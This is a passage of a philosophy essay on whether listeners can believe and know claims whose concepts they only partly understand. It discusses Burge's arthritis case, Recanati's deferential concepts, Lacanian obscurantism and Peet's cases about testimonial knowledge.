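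The argument from absurdity is weaker than it looks. Replacing a word with its definition can make a sensible report of a belief silly, even if the believer is using the concept. When Burge thought that a fortnight was ten days, he did not think that fourteen days were ten days. Arthur's friend is harder to deal with, though his case may only show that people can borrow a concept from one another without a word for it. Even if McKinsey is right, the listener gains something worth having. A woman whose doctor tells her she has arthritis will believe of that disease that she has it, and whether she is right will depend on the state of her joints. McKinsey denies only that she thinks of the disease as doctors do.

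Donald Davidson rejected a different premise, that we must give the patient's words the meaning they have in his community. He thought that a speaker's meaning depends largely on how he intends his hearers to understand him, and that we should interpret his words in light of his other beliefs. We might then take "arthritis" as the patient's own word for a wider class of ailments, in which case he may have been right about his thigh and wrong only about how other people use the word.

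On this view, if a doctor once told the patient that he had arthritis in his wrists, the patient came to believe only that his wrists had some ailment of this wider class, which is less than the doctor said. Since hardly any two people have the same beliefs about a disease, speakers would seldom pass on exactly the claims they make. Davidson might have accepted this, because he did not think communication requires people to mean the same things by their words. But the patient's reaction counts against Davidson, because he did not insist afterwards that he had been right, so he evidently wanted the doctor to understand "arthritis" in its ordinary sense.

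Åsa Wikforss, whose objection Sawyer discusses, doubts that the patient has misunderstood the concept. Experts can be wrong about what a disease is. Future doctors might discover that arthritis affects ligaments too, and they would have learned something about arthritis rather than started talking about a different disease. So perhaps the patient understands the concept fully and just has an unusual medical theory.

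Sawyer answers that Burge can stipulate that "arthritis", in his story, correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. The reader then knows that the patient is wrong, even if people in the story cannot tell whether the mistake is the patient's or the dictionary's. Some real mistakes are surely like the patient's. If someone applies "sofa" as readily to overstuffed armchairs as to sofas, the most likely explanation is that she has only partly grasped the concept of a sofa, not that she has a theory about furniture.

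### Greenberg: deference is beside the point

Philosophers who accept Burge's premise usually explain it by deference. On their account, the patient can think about arthritis because he relies on doctors to settle what the word means, and the doctors have mastered the concept. Recanati calls the mental device that lets people borrow concepts this way a "deferential operator".

Greenberg calls deference a red herring. He criticizes a family of theories that explain having a concept as being disposed to use it correctly. Some require people to be disposed to draw the right inferences, such as from walking to moving. Others require a symbol in the person's mind to respond reliably to the right things, as a symbol for red would to red things. Both kinds in effect require mastery of the concept. Neither can account for Burge's patient, so their defenders add an exception for people who defer.

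Greenberg argues that the exception covers too few cases. Judges weighed risks long before most of them knew any economics. Someone reading an old judgment may naturally say that the judge thought people should take a precaution when its expected utility exceeds its cost. The judge had probably not mastered the concept of expected utility (roughly, how good the possible results are, weighted by how likely they are), and he may not have known that others used it. He was not deferring to economists. A woman who mastered a difficult concept at school and has half forgotten it without realising it is not deferring to experts either.

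Greenberg's best example is Isaac Newton. In developing the calculus, Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series. The sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, for example, have the limit 1. In the modern definition, a sequence of numbers $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ has the limit $L$ if

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is an } N \text{ such that } |a_n - L| < \varepsilon \text{ for all } n > N.$$

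A sequence of numbers has the limit $L$ if, however close to $L$ you want the numbers to be, they eventually get that close and stay there. Mathematicians worked this out only in the nineteenth century. Newton knew the idea was crucial to his work, but his best attempts to explain it were confused. He could not have deferred to someone who understood limits better, because nobody did.

One can reply that these reports are loose talk. This is quite plausible for the judge, who may only have thought, using concepts he had fully mastered, that a precaution is worth taking if it is likely to do more good than harm. It is less plausible for Newton, since it is hard to find an idea he had mastered that could play the role of limits in his mathematics. Greenberg adds that philosophers have a theoretical motive for dismissing such reports while accepting the one about Burge's patient, because they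 believe their theories can explain cases of deference but not the others. He argues that these theories cannot explain cases of deference either.

Suppose you can recognise jazz and a friend cannot, but she would change her use of the word if you corrected her or if she noticed that she used it differently from you. According to the second kind of theory, she has the concept only if a symbol in her mind responds reliably to jazz. Her deference does not ensure this. You may be out of the room or have no opinion about the record, or she may not realise that you are correcting her. If you make a mistake, she will copy it. Most of the time she will not consult you, because she thinks she knows what jazz is. Saying that she would get it right under ideal conditions does not help, because those conditions turn out to be whatever it would take for her to get it right.

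Jerry Fodor, who held a theory of this second kind, described deference as a way of using experts as instruments. That description fits a prospector who sends a rock to a laboratory before calling it gold, but not Burge's patient, who called the ailment in his thigh "arthritis" before he saw the doctor.

A stricter definition of deference would not help. If people defer only when they acquire the expert's dispositions, hardly anyone who talks about viruses, megabytes or minor chords is deferring. Deference is common if it requires only a readiness to accept correction, but that readiness does not supply the dispositions. A theorist could say instead that deference is a second way of having a concept, besides mastery. She would then have to explain what the doctor and the patient share that lets them both think about arthritis, which could no longer be a disposition to use the concept correctly.

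Greenberg tentatively suggests that Burge's patient and the doctor are answerable to the same standard. Each makes a mistake if he counts an ailment of the thigh as arthritis, though only the doctor is disposed to avoid it. Greenberg (2010) writes in *Thoughts Without Masters* that a thinker can be responsible to a standard she lacks the ability to satisfy. Deference is one way of becoming answerable to a standard, and the community is only one possible source of standards.

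### Concepts that nobody has mastered

If Greenberg is right about Newton, people can have thoughts containing a concept that nobody has mastered. He also gives the example of people before modern science, who could believe that a ring was gold. Mastering the concept of gold arguably involves being ready to infer that a piece of gold has the same underlying nature as other gold, but we do not assume that these people would have made that inference.

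A listener can therefore believe a claim on a speaker's word even if the speaker has not mastered the concepts in it. A student who believed Newton about the limit of some series would have believed something definite and true, even though neither of them could have said clearly what a limit was. Longer chains of testimony also need not start with anyone who fully understood the claim. The lack of an expert does not show that a listener's belief is empty, meaning that the sentence she holds true expresses no definite claim as she uses it.

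But some obscure sentences may still express nothing. If no one alive at the time could state the standard Newton was answerable to, something other than people's understanding must have determined it. With gold, the metal itself could set the standard, because its samples had a common nature before anyone knew what that nature was. Newton's case is less clear. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed how to build the calculus rigorously on infinitely small quantities, which Newton had also used at times. Robinson's approach and the modern definition of a limit give the same answers for particular series, so Newton's correct answers cannot show which of the two ideas he was working toward. It is harder still to say what would set the standard for Bob's belief about the Trinity if his teacher and the teacher's teachers understood it no better than he does.

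### How little is too little?

Burge cannot accept that everyone who trusts a sentence believes what it means. The lorry driver trusted the Welsh sign and would no doubt have accepted correction from any Welsh speaker, but he did not believe what the sign meant.

Burge excludes some people by requiring general competence in the language, and he sets aside radical misunderstandings, slips and malapropisms. He was less sure where radical misunderstanding begins. In 1979 he was not convinced that we should refuse to take literally a person who says that an orangutan is a fruit drink, though he later gave up this example. He also thought that people could think about some things while knowing very little about them. In *Other Bodies* (1982), he allows that a man can think about aluminium or elms without a clear idea of how they look, feel or smell.

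Greenberg, citing the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, mentions a more definite minimum. Plausibly, the person must know something like the word's grammatical category and roughly what kind of thing it refers to. The lorry driver doesn't meet this minimum, but Burge's patient easily does, since he knows that arthritis is a painful disease. Lisa meets it too, because she knows that suns are things like the Sun. Sperber's man who heard about stagflation on the news also meets it if he knows that stagflation is something that happens to economies.

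The pharmacist's customer is harder to classify. She can tell from the sentence that "potentiates" is a verb for something grapefruit juice does to her pill. But if she has no idea whether the juice makes the pill stronger, weaker or poisonous, she may believe only the metalinguistic claim that the juice does whatever the pharmacist calls "potentiating".

The people at the Minnesota State Fair who connected an "occult infection" with a curse are also borderline cases. Suppose a doctor tells one of them that he has an occult infection, and later explains that "occult" means hidden. He might say that he was right about having an occult infection but wrong about what it was. He might equally say that he had misunderstood, and had believed that somebody had cursed him. Burge's argument gives no reason to prefer either description.

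Burge's argument cannot set a minimum level of understanding for thinking with a concept, because it requires only that people sometimes think with concepts they partly understand. It starts from our willingness to report the patient's belief in his own words, and that willingness fades gradually as the mistakes get worse. The patient's readiness to accept correction does not set a minimum either. It shows that he intends to use the word as other people do, but someone who does not understand the word at all can intend that too.

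## Borrowing a concept from someone else, and what happens when nobody has it

Burge's patient knew a good deal about arthritis before his doctor corrected him. Recanati considers a patient who has no idea what arthritis is, not even a mistaken one. Her doctor tells her, "You have arthritis," and she tells her husband, "I have arthritis." Recanati claims that she nevertheless believes what the doctor told her, because she has borrowed his concept. He also thinks borrowing can fail, since people may pass a word along when none of them has a concept for it.

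### The deferential operator

To believe that she has arthritis, the patient needs a concept of arthritis, which she seems to lack. Recanati replies that she lacks the doctor's concept of arthritis but has a different one. He distinguishes a concept's content, roughly what it is about, from its character, the rule that fixes the content in a given context. The word "I", for example, always refers to whoever is speaking, so its rule is the same for everybody but its content changes with the speaker.

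Two different rules can also lead to the same content. When the doctor says "you" and the patient says "I", they follow different rules but refer to the same woman. Recanati thinks "arthritis" works in much the same way in their remarks. The doctor thinks of the disease directly, as something he can recognise and treat, while the patient thinks of it as whatever the doctor means by "arthritis".

Recanati represents her concept with a "deferential operator", $R_x(s)$, where $s$ is a word and $x$ is the person or community she gets it from. The operator is the mental equivalent of quotation marks, and it follows this rule:

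$$\text{the content of } R_x(s) = \text{the content that } s \text{ has for } x$$

The patient's concept is $R_{\text{doctor}}(\text{arthritis})$. For the doctor, the word's content is a certain disease of the joints, so the patient's concept has that content too. Her belief is therefore true if she has the disease and false if she doesn't.

Donnellan would say that she believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati agrees that the word plays a part, but he puts it in the rule, not in the content. Suppose English speakers had called measles "arthritis". She would then have had an ailment called "arthritis" only if she had measles. But her actual belief is about her joints, and naming diseases differently could not make it true or false. Likewise, when she thinks "I am tired", her thought is about herself, not about the word "I".

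Concepts are therefore very easy to acquire. Ruth Millikan, whom Recanati quotes, remarks that just by mentioning African dormice she has given her readers a concept of them, and they can now wonder what the animals are like.

Borrowed concepts may be too easy to acquire. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield gives the example of a diner who knows no Czech, looks at a menu and says, "For lunch I shall have 'kachna'." The word means duck, so on Recanati's account the diner believes that he will have duck, even though he may not expect duck to arrive. If people can borrow one word, it is not obvious why they cannot borrow a whole sentence. The lorry driver would then have believed that the road was unsuitable for heavy vehicles even as he drove on. Recanati could restrict borrowing to single words, or accept that the driver had this belief but could not use it. In any case, a listener may gain little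 from having a belief with the speaker's content. The patient cannot even infer from hers that something is wrong with her joints.

### Elms and water

People also rely on experts for words they understand. Hilary Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech, and Recanati says he can't either. Both need other people's help to apply "elm" to the trees in an ordinary park. We can all tell water from gin or olive oil without such help, but not from every possible liquid. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. A visitor would call it water and be wrong, and only a chemist could tell him so.

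Recanati concludes that someone might associate one of three kinds of concept with such a word. A chemist has a scientific concept of water. The rest of us have a basic concept, which lets us pick out the samples around us. The nature of those samples settles what else counts as water, even if nobody knows what that nature is. Putnam's concept of an elm is deferential. He knows little more than that elms are deciduous trees that people call "elms".

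Recanati argues that Putnam's word "elm" can mean something definite even though Putnam knows little about elms. Our knowledge does not settle what counts as water either, which depends partly on the liquid in our rivers. Similarly, what Putnam means by "elm" depends partly on the trees that his better-informed neighbours call "elms".

The comparison holds only if he has such neighbours. "Water" would still refer to water even if there were no chemists. But if everybody used "elm" as Putnam does, each relying on others to know which trees are elms, the word would not refer to any kind of tree.

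### How borrowing turns into understanding

Woodfield accepted that the diner with the Czech menu uses something like the deferential operator. He doubted that people who partly understand a word, such as Burge's patient, do the same. The diner knows that he is quoting a word he does not understand, whereas Burge's patient thought he was just talking about his thigh. Understanding also grows by degrees, but a word is either in quotation marks or not, so learners who began with a quoted word and ended with an ordinary concept would have to switch from one to the other at a particular moment.

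Recanati accepted both points and changed his account. He first considered whether the mind might leave an unfamiliar word unmarked and interpret it deferentially only if it could find no other meaning. He rejected this because he thinks people can only think with symbols that already have a meaning, at least in the sense of having a rule, and the proposal would require a word to be part of someone's thought before it had a meaning.

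Recanati decided instead that public words are concepts. Someone who picks up the word "elm" acquires a deferential concept without putting anything in quotation marks. When she later learns to recognise elms, she links that concept to a second one, much as you might realise that the man in front of you is the man you saw the other day. The two concepts eventually merge. Recanati says he does not know how to describe the merging, but he has no doubt that it can be gradual. This removes the sudden switch, but it does not explain what someone halfway through the process, like Burge's patient, has in mind.

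### Where the borrowing has to stop

The patient's husband may borrow "arthritis" from her, as she borrowed it from the doctor. According to Recanati's Groundedness Thesis, such a chain must end in someone who uses the word without borrowing it. Otherwise nobody in the chain expresses anything definite.

Woodfield objected that a chain of deference need not have a last link. Suppose three scientists are studying a disease. The first relies on the other two about some aspects of it, and they rely on her about others. If a fourth turns up with new evidence, all three will rely on him. Each of them defers to somebody when using the name of the disease. Recanati replied that these scientists depend on each other the way we depend on chemists about water. The thesis is only about people whose word would have no content at all unless they deferred to somebody else. If each scientist can recognise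 a patient with the disease, each can end a chain.

*Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns 2020) discusses another of Woodfield's objections. A boy called Alf has learned the word "synecdoche" from his teacher. He tells a linguist that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. She answers that it is full of figures of speech but that very few of them are synecdoches, and Alf accepts this. His teacher, however, had the word slightly wrong. A synecdoche names a whole after one of its parts, as when a captain calls his sailors "hands", but the teacher used the word for any metonymy, such as calling the monarchy "the Crown". If Alf's word means what it means to his teacher, he said that Cicero's prose is full of metonymies, so the linguist did not contradict him. And if he then started borrowing the word from her, it follows that he did not change his mind, although he clearly did.

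To solve this, Thuns takes up a distinction between relying on people for what a word means and relying on them for whether a claim is true. You can rely on someone for the truth without any words, as when you follow a silent hunter who knows where the deer are. Alf relied on his teacher for the truth about Cicero, but he relied on experts in rhetoric generally for the meaning of "synecdoche". Similarly, a patient whose doctor is good at spotting arthritis but has false ideas about it still means by "arthritis" what medicine means by it. Villanueva Fernández (2006), in *Ascriptions with an Attitude*, calls this default deference, as opposed to deliberately using a word in somebody else's sense. Recanati can accept this, since he allows $x$ to be a community, but he then has to give up the claim that the patient's word gets its content from her own doctor.

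Thuns thinks appealing to the community is not enough. Whole communities of experts can be wrong, as when they took fire to be an element, and they still disagree about what justice and democracy are. To be sure of ending the chain, we would need ideal experts at the end of all inquiry, and Thuns finds it far-fetched that our words get their meaning from people who may never exist. He would rather drop the Groundedness Thesis and accept that many words have no fully settled content, though they seem to us to have one. For example, biologists found that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to other reptiles. English speakers could have started calling birds reptiles, but they didn't, and neither choice seems like a mistake about what "reptile" had always meant.

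His argument is more convincing for justice than for fire. Someone can have Recanati's basic concept of fire without a correct theory of it, as long as she can pick out examples. People who thought fire was an element could still recognize it. Nobody can point to justice in this way, but people who disagree about what it is will still agree that it is unjust to hang a man for somebody else's crime, so they have some examples to start from.

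In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch defend the more radical view that people can share a content without deferring to anyone, whether experts or their community. If they are right, the patient may still believe that she has arthritis, but not because she defers to medicine. We would still want to know what she believes if the word she picked up never had a content.

### When nobody has the concept

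Woodfield imagines a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened" beings, although not even their guru understands the phrase. On Recanati's theory, they have a concept whose rule is to take the phrase to mean what the guru means by it. But the rule gives the phrase no meaning, just as "that" refers to nothing when somebody points into an empty corner, so their belief is empty. They do have related beliefs, such as that the guru said this and that the two men have something admirable in common.

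Taken literally, the Groundedness Thesis allows this case, because the guru invented the phrase and the chain of borrowing ends with him. Recanati must mean that the last person in the chain has a concept of her own, and he writes in one place that she must have mastered it. But that requirement is too strict if Newton had not mastered the concept of a limit. Newton differed from the guru because his answers about particular series were right or wrong regardless of what he said about them. If the guru calls Lennon alpha-enlightened, no independent fact could make him wrong.

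Recanati himself once belonged to something like a sect. As he told Belleri and Palmira in *Conversation with François Recanati* (2014), a French philosophy student in the early 1970s was expected to pick a guru, and he picked Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst famous for being hard to understand. Recanati trusted Lacan to tell the truth, tried without much success to understand him, and learned to imitate him so well that Lacan invited him to speak at his celebrity-filled seminar. Recanati became famous at once. Yet he could not understand his own writings and needed Lacan to tell him whether he was on the right track.

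Van Rillaer (2017), in *Un déconverti du lacanisme*, recounts that Lacanians had meanwhile come to regard Recanati as a "subject supposed to know", Lacan's term for someone whom others credit with knowledge. A newcomer who learned a term from Recanati would have borrowed it from a man who did not understand it and hoped that Lacan did.

Recanati bought some books by Oxford philosophers, meaning to use them in support of Lacan. He found that he understood them, and soon he could understand his own writing too. Within months, in 1975, he had given up Lacan's ideas altogether. His experience showed only that he himself could not use Lacan's terms without Lacan's approval, not that the terms were empty.

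### Why readers take obscurity for depth

Buekens and Boudry (2014) argue in *The Dark Side of the Loon* that nobody understands Lacan's central terms. Comparing his interpreters, they found that one of these terms, "the Other", can stand for other people, society, the law, one's mother, the psychoanalyst, the opposite sex, or one's own body or language. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek has applied it to the simulated world in *The Matrix*. Lacan told his readers that they did not have to understand his writings, and that it was all the better if they didn't, since that would give them an opportunity to explain the writings.

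Buekens and Boudry call this kind of writing obscurantism and distinguish it from bullshit, as Harry Frankfurt defined it. A bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, but he may say it clearly. It is never clear what an obscurantist is claiming, though he presents it as a profound insight. He need not be a fraud, because he may have deceived himself.

Normally we work out what a speaker means and then decide whether to believe him. According to Buekens and Boudry, an obscurantist gets readers to accept his statements before they understand them, by promising that understanding will come later. The two suggest that readers don't give up because people hate losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. Just as people sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket, a reader who has spent years on Lacan would be reluctant to conclude that there was nothing to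 find.

This is plausible, but Buekens and Boudry extrapolate from research on other kinds of decision and have no data on Lacan's readers. It also does not fit Recanati very well. He had invested a great deal in Lacan and owed his reputation to him, yet he left within months of finding something better. By his own account, he had stayed because he knew no other way of doing philosophy.

Sperber's explanation also applies to readers who have only just begun. In *The Guru Effect*, he argues that people often judge a text profound because they have failed to grasp it, and that they do so through habits that usually serve them well. We expect what people tell us to be worth the effort of understanding, so when a speaker we trust is hard to follow, we expect to learn something more important than usual. The French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), borrows an example from the philosopher Paul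 Grice. A critic who writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home" obviously means more than that she sang it.

Readers go wrong when they treat the depth they expected as further evidence of the author's merit. Sperber compares them to people who consult fortune tellers. In his example, a fortune teller sees a tall man, a bird, and loved ones who are suffering. Her client is amazed, because everyone fell ill after Christmas Eve and the man who sold them the turkey was very tall. The vaguer a statement is, the more easily a trusting listener will find a reading that confirms his trust. If many readers do this, each one's admiration gives others a reason to admire the author too, and Sperber thinks the author's reputation can then grow out of all proportion.

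He quotes difficult sentences by Heidegger, Sartre, McLuhan and Derrida, and allows that they may each have had an important thought they could not put more simply. The guru effect explains why readers would go on admiring such sentences even if they were empty, but it would work just as well on deep ones.

### Telling a borrowed belief from an empty one

A listener cannot tell by introspection whether her belief is borrowed or empty, because that depends on whether anyone else has the concept. At most she can notice that she does not understand a word and is relying on someone else for its meaning. Sperber describes a girl called Lucie, whose teacher tells her that cucumbers are 95% water. She is puzzled, because water is runny and cucumbers are not, but she trusts her teacher and believes it. She also believes that God is everywhere, because her parents and catechism teachers have told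 her so. Both statements baffle her, and she cannot yet tell that she will come to understand the one about cucumbers.

To find out more, she has to investigate the people she relies on, and she can begin by asking her source what he means. A doctor, for example, can explain "arthritis" in other words and show her an X-ray of an inflamed joint. If the source cannot explain what he means, that counts against him but isn't decisive, because Newton could not explain limits very well either.

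A more revealing test is whether people who are supposed to have the concept agree about new cases. We could have several doctors examine the same patients separately and see whether they diagnose arthritis in the same ones, or ask several Lacanians who or what occupies the place of the Other in a novel that is new to them. The cases must be new because members of a sect can easily agree on a list of enlightened beings they have all memorized. Agreement about cases matters more than agreement about definitions, since even experts on justice disagree about how to define it.

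Another sign is whether anyone but the authority can detect a mistake. A second doctor can find that the first one was wrong about a patient's joints. When Recanati wrote about Lacan's ideas, only Lacan could tell him whether he had got them right. After Lacan died, nobody could, and his followers split into factions and quarrelled over his legacy. This is fairly good evidence that they do not share a concept of the Other, but not that none of them has one, since an individual analyst may use the term in a definite way of her own.

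### Is the content definite?

Sperber treats a word in mental quotation marks as a placeholder for a concept that the listener has yet to develop, and until she develops it, what she believes remains more or less indeterminate. Recanati holds that the word already has a definite content, which she gets from someone else.

Sperber and Recanati are partly describing different things. The patient has only a vague grasp of what she believes, since for all she knows arthritis might be a rash or an ear infection. But what would make her belief true is definite, as it was for Sperber's man who heard about stagflation. Sperber's thesis was about which claim the listener believes, and on that question Recanati has the better argument whenever there is a concept to borrow.

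When there is no such concept, Recanati holds that the sentence has no content, while Sperber would say that it has many possible readings and that the believer is committed only to the right one. Sperber's description fits the behaviour of Lacan's readers, who do find meanings in his sentences and draw conclusions from them. But it requires that one of the readings be right. Suppose the guru announces that "alpha-enlightened" means free of envy. His followers will probably say they had always believed this about Lennon, but they would have said the same if he had announced that it meant being kind to animals. Before the announcement, nothing made either reading the right one, so they did not yet believe anything about Lennon that could be true or false.

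Bob's belief that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one may be different, because a Christian can say that God understands it even if no theologian does. The chain of borrowing would then end with God, and Bob's belief would have a definite content that no human being has grasped. If there is no God, the belief has a content only if the people who framed the doctrine meant something definite by it. Bob and an atheist can therefore disagree about whether the belief has any content, as well as about whether it is true.

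## Whether a listener can know what they only partly understand

Suppose Recanati is right and the patient who tells her husband "I have arthritis" believes exactly what her doctor told her. She may still not know it. If the doctor was guessing, she is no better off than Wilma, who believed Fred when he was making things up. She might also fail to know it because she understands "arthritis" so poorly that she could easily have formed a different belief, which would make it partly luck that she has the right one.

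### Burge's two principles

Burge examined the warrant for trusting speakers in *Content Preservation* (1993) and several later papers. He holds that a listener uses one ability to understand what people say and another to form beliefs based on it. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Graham states a principle for each. According to the Understanding Principle, a listener who seems to understand someone as asserting something is entitled to believe that someone did assert it. According to the Acceptance Principle, she is then entitled to believe what was asserted. Good reasons for doubt can cancel either entitlement. Without them, she need not show that her understanding or her informants are reliable, although both must in fact be reliable in normal conditions.

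These entitlements are not enough for knowledge. Suppose Steve knows from observation that housecats are smaller than koalas, and tells Rachel, who had no idea. Her entitlement gives her some warrant, but whether she knows also depends on Steve's observations. They help make believing him a good route to the truth, even though she does not acquire them herself. Similarly, the patient's knowledge that she has arthritis would rest largely on an examination whose results she could not have read.

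Burge also distinguishes two ways of understanding a speaker, which he calls comprehension and interpretation. Comprehension is immediate and takes no reasoning, as when someone who knows English hears "Cats are smaller than elephants". Interpretation draws on whatever you know about the speaker and the situation. If somebody points at a desk and says "That is brand new", you have to look at what she is pointing to. You may also need to work out which Phillip a speaker means, or whether she is joking. Comprehension comes with an entitlement, but interpretation is mostly inference, so it needs reasons. Pettit (2009), in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension*, defends a related view with evidence from psychology. He argues that if something like a separate module in the mind handles grammar and word meaning, a listener's command of the language is not part of her grounds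 for knowing what someone said.

On Burge's theory, oddly, listeners seem to be better off if they don't notice that they don't understand a word. Burge's patient thinks he knows what "arthritis" means, so no question of interpretation comes up, and he can rely on his entitlement. The pharmacist's customer realises that she has never met the word "potentiates", so she has to guess its meaning from the context and needs reasons for her guess.

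Burge can reply that a listener who misunderstands gains little. A patient who is confident that "benign" means dangerous may be entitled to his belief that he has a dangerous tumour, since he hasn't been careless and people who seem to understand an ordinary remark usually do. But the belief is false, so the entitlement doesn't give him any knowledge about his tumour.

### Messages the listener cannot make out

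The Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept what somebody presents as true only if it is "intelligible to him" and he has no stronger reasons against it. Begby quotes the original wording from *Content Preservation* in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's book of the same name. The principle does not forbid a person to accept a message that is unintelligible to him, but he must get his warrant from somewhere else.

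Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's reason for the restriction in two steps. An intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and rationality is a sign of truth, because a rational being has mostly true beliefs. Rational people do lie, but Burge answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so a liar's reason is not fulfilling all its functions. Graham objects that things can have a function they rarely perform, as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs but hardly any of them do.

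Even if Burge's argument works, it starts from intelligibility, so it does not apply to a listener who can make no sense of the message. The lorry driver can tell from the post and metal plate that rational people put up the Welsh sign, but he infers this from what he knows about signs, without understanding this one.

The wording of Burge's Acceptance Principle leaves open how intelligible a message has to be. Graham describes the purest cases of comprehension as requiring only mastery of the concepts. If the principle also required mastery, Burge's arthritis patient could not rely on it for anything his doctor told him about arthritis, and most other patients would be in the same position. A weaker requirement, that the listener can think the thought even if he grasps it imperfectly, would fit Burge's earlier work better. But the principle would then face an old problem, because nobody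 can say how much understanding that takes.

### Is hearing the words part of the warrant?

In 1993 Burge also claimed that the warrant for believing what one is told can be independent of experience. A mathematician who has worked it out might tell Rick that 65,537 is prime. Rick has to hear her words, but Burge thought that hearing them merely triggered his understanding, much as a diagram can help someone see a truth of geometry without being evidence for it. Rick could then know that 65,537 is prime as independently of experience as she does.

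Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, gave a good reason to doubt this. Suppose Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben later finds out that he hallucinated Mary, he loses his reason for believing in the stop sign. But a student who learns that she hallucinated the diagram for a theorem keeps her reason for believing the theorem, provided she still sees why it is true. Ben's warrant therefore included the fact that Mary told him about the sign, and he had to hear her to know that.

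Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, attacked Burge's argument, which she read as assuming that a perception can support a belief only if both are about the same things. Yet seeing that the lights are on in a professor's office can support the belief that he is in. Graham replies that Burge never relied on this assumption. By 2011, however, Burge had withdrawn his claim that the warrant is a priori on other grounds, because human beings always take in speech by perceiving it, and the accuracy of that perception is part of what makes their comprehension reliable. He now calls the warrant empirical, but "barely" so.

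### Must the listener know what the speaker said?

If Ben's warrant includes the fact that Mary said it, it seems natural that Ben must know what she said. According to Peet's *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said*, Fricker, Goldberg and Malmgren all accept some such requirement. Malmgren points out that a man asked how he knows it is raining may answer "John said so". He is apparently giving part of his reason, and it would be a poor reason if he did not know that John had said so. Goldberg worries that a listener who doesn't know what the speaker said might have believed the same thing whatever the speaker had said, and so might have believed it even if it was false.

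Peet argues that the requirement is mistaken. He assumes that a speaker says something only if she intends to say it, and that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning it could not easily have been false. In his case MAD SCIENTIST, a scientist has put a chip in the brain of Sally, who loves cars. Whenever she is near a fuel-efficient car, the chip picks one of two values at random. On the first value it switches off, and on the second it makes her utter the words "That is a fuel efficient car", but only if she does not intend to comment on the car's fuel efficiency herself.

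Sally is out walking with Matt when she sees a particularly fuel-efficient car. She hesitates to mention it because she does not know whether he is interested in cars, then on a whim says, "That is a fuel efficient car!" Matt believes her. Neither of them knows about the chip, which has picked the second value, so Sally would have said the same words even if she had decided to keep quiet.

Matt's belief about the car is safe, because Sally knows her cars and the chip never makes her utter the sentence near an inefficient car. But his belief that she meant to tell him about the car is not safe. She very nearly decided not to tell him, in which case the chip would have made her utter the words anyway and Matt would have noticed no difference. Peet concludes that Matt learns from Sally that the car is fuel efficient without knowing that she said so.

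One could reply that Matt does know what Sally meant, and that knowledge does not have to be safe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a man in a psychology experiment who drinks a glass of orange juice, sees seven flashes and correctly reports seven. He was nearly assigned to a group whose juice contained a drug that would have made him miscount, yet he seems to know how many flashes he saw. Peet doubts that the man knows this, but also changes his own story to avoid the dispute. In the new version, Sally has been remarking on cars all afternoon, and the chip has produced most of the remarks. Matt has repeatedly been wrong about her intentions, so it is hard to believe that he knows them on the one occasion when he happens to be right, even though everything he has come to believe about the cars is true.

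Tomas Bogardus defends the man in the experiment differently. He holds that the man was at risk only before he drank the juice, and that his belief was safe once he had the harmless glass. Similarly, one might say that Matt was no longer at risk once Sally decided to speak. Peet answers that this depends on whether we hold her decision fixed, which we shouldn't do if the question is whether Matt could have been wrong about it. The version with a whole afternoon of remarks also makes it hard to see Matt's success as anything but luck.

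Perhaps Sally is not testifying when the chip controls her, and is more like a gauge. Peet can accept this, because on this occasion she spoke for herself, so Matt's belief does come from testimony. Matt's only evidence about her intentions is that the words came out of her mouth, and he would have had the same evidence if the chip had controlled her.

Because brain chips are far-fetched, Peet adds a case called MURDERER. Sally and Matt are investigating a series of killings by one person. Sally stands over the body of Frank, the latest victim, in a room covered with insane etchings, and phones Matt to say, "The murderer is clearly insane." She could mean the murderer of Frank or the murderer they are investigating. Matt correctly takes her to mean the latter, but he could not have told which she meant. He still seems to learn from her that this person is insane.

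A critic might say that Sally was referring to a particular individual, so she could have meant only one thing. Peet therefore offers a variant with several murderers, in which Sally says "Every murderer is clearly insane" and could mean every murderer they are investigating or everyone who has murdered a member of a certain secret society. Another critic might say that she asserted all these claims at once. Peet answers that Matt may not know whether his reading is among them. Suppose he has been thinking all day about the murderer's links to gangs, while Sally has been thinking about financial crimes. Her remark covers the gangs only because she noticed a gang sign on the victim's arm just before she phoned, and Matt would have understood her the same way if she had missed it.

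The case of small children may be a simpler reason to reject the requirement. They learn from what people tell them, but they may not yet have the concept of saying or asserting something, and without it they cannot know that anyone has asserted anything. Graham mentions this problem and David Hunter's view that understanding an assertion is not the same as believing that someone made it.

Peet's cases are convincing, but they do little to show that people can know what they only half understand. Matt knows every word Sally uses, and he can be wrong about what she meant and still believe something true, because the chip works only near efficient cars and the man who murdered Frank is the man they are investigating. A wrong guess about a half-understood word seldom leaves the listener with a true belief. If the pharmacist's customer guesses that "potentiates" means "weakens", she will believe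 something false, and she might take an extra pill to compensate.

Pollock (2023), in *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation*, recounts a case of Peet's own. A hungry friend asks Matt whether there is anything to eat, and he says, "There isn't any food." He might mean that he has none himself, that he and his housemate have none, or that there is none he is willing to share. Some of these claims may be true and others false. Even if the friend settles on a true one, she could easily have settled on a false one, so Peet denies that she knows it. In all these cases, it matters whether the listener could easily have ended up with a false belief, and sometimes she could not have, even without knowing exactly what the speaker said.

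### Goldberg: relying on a stranger's words

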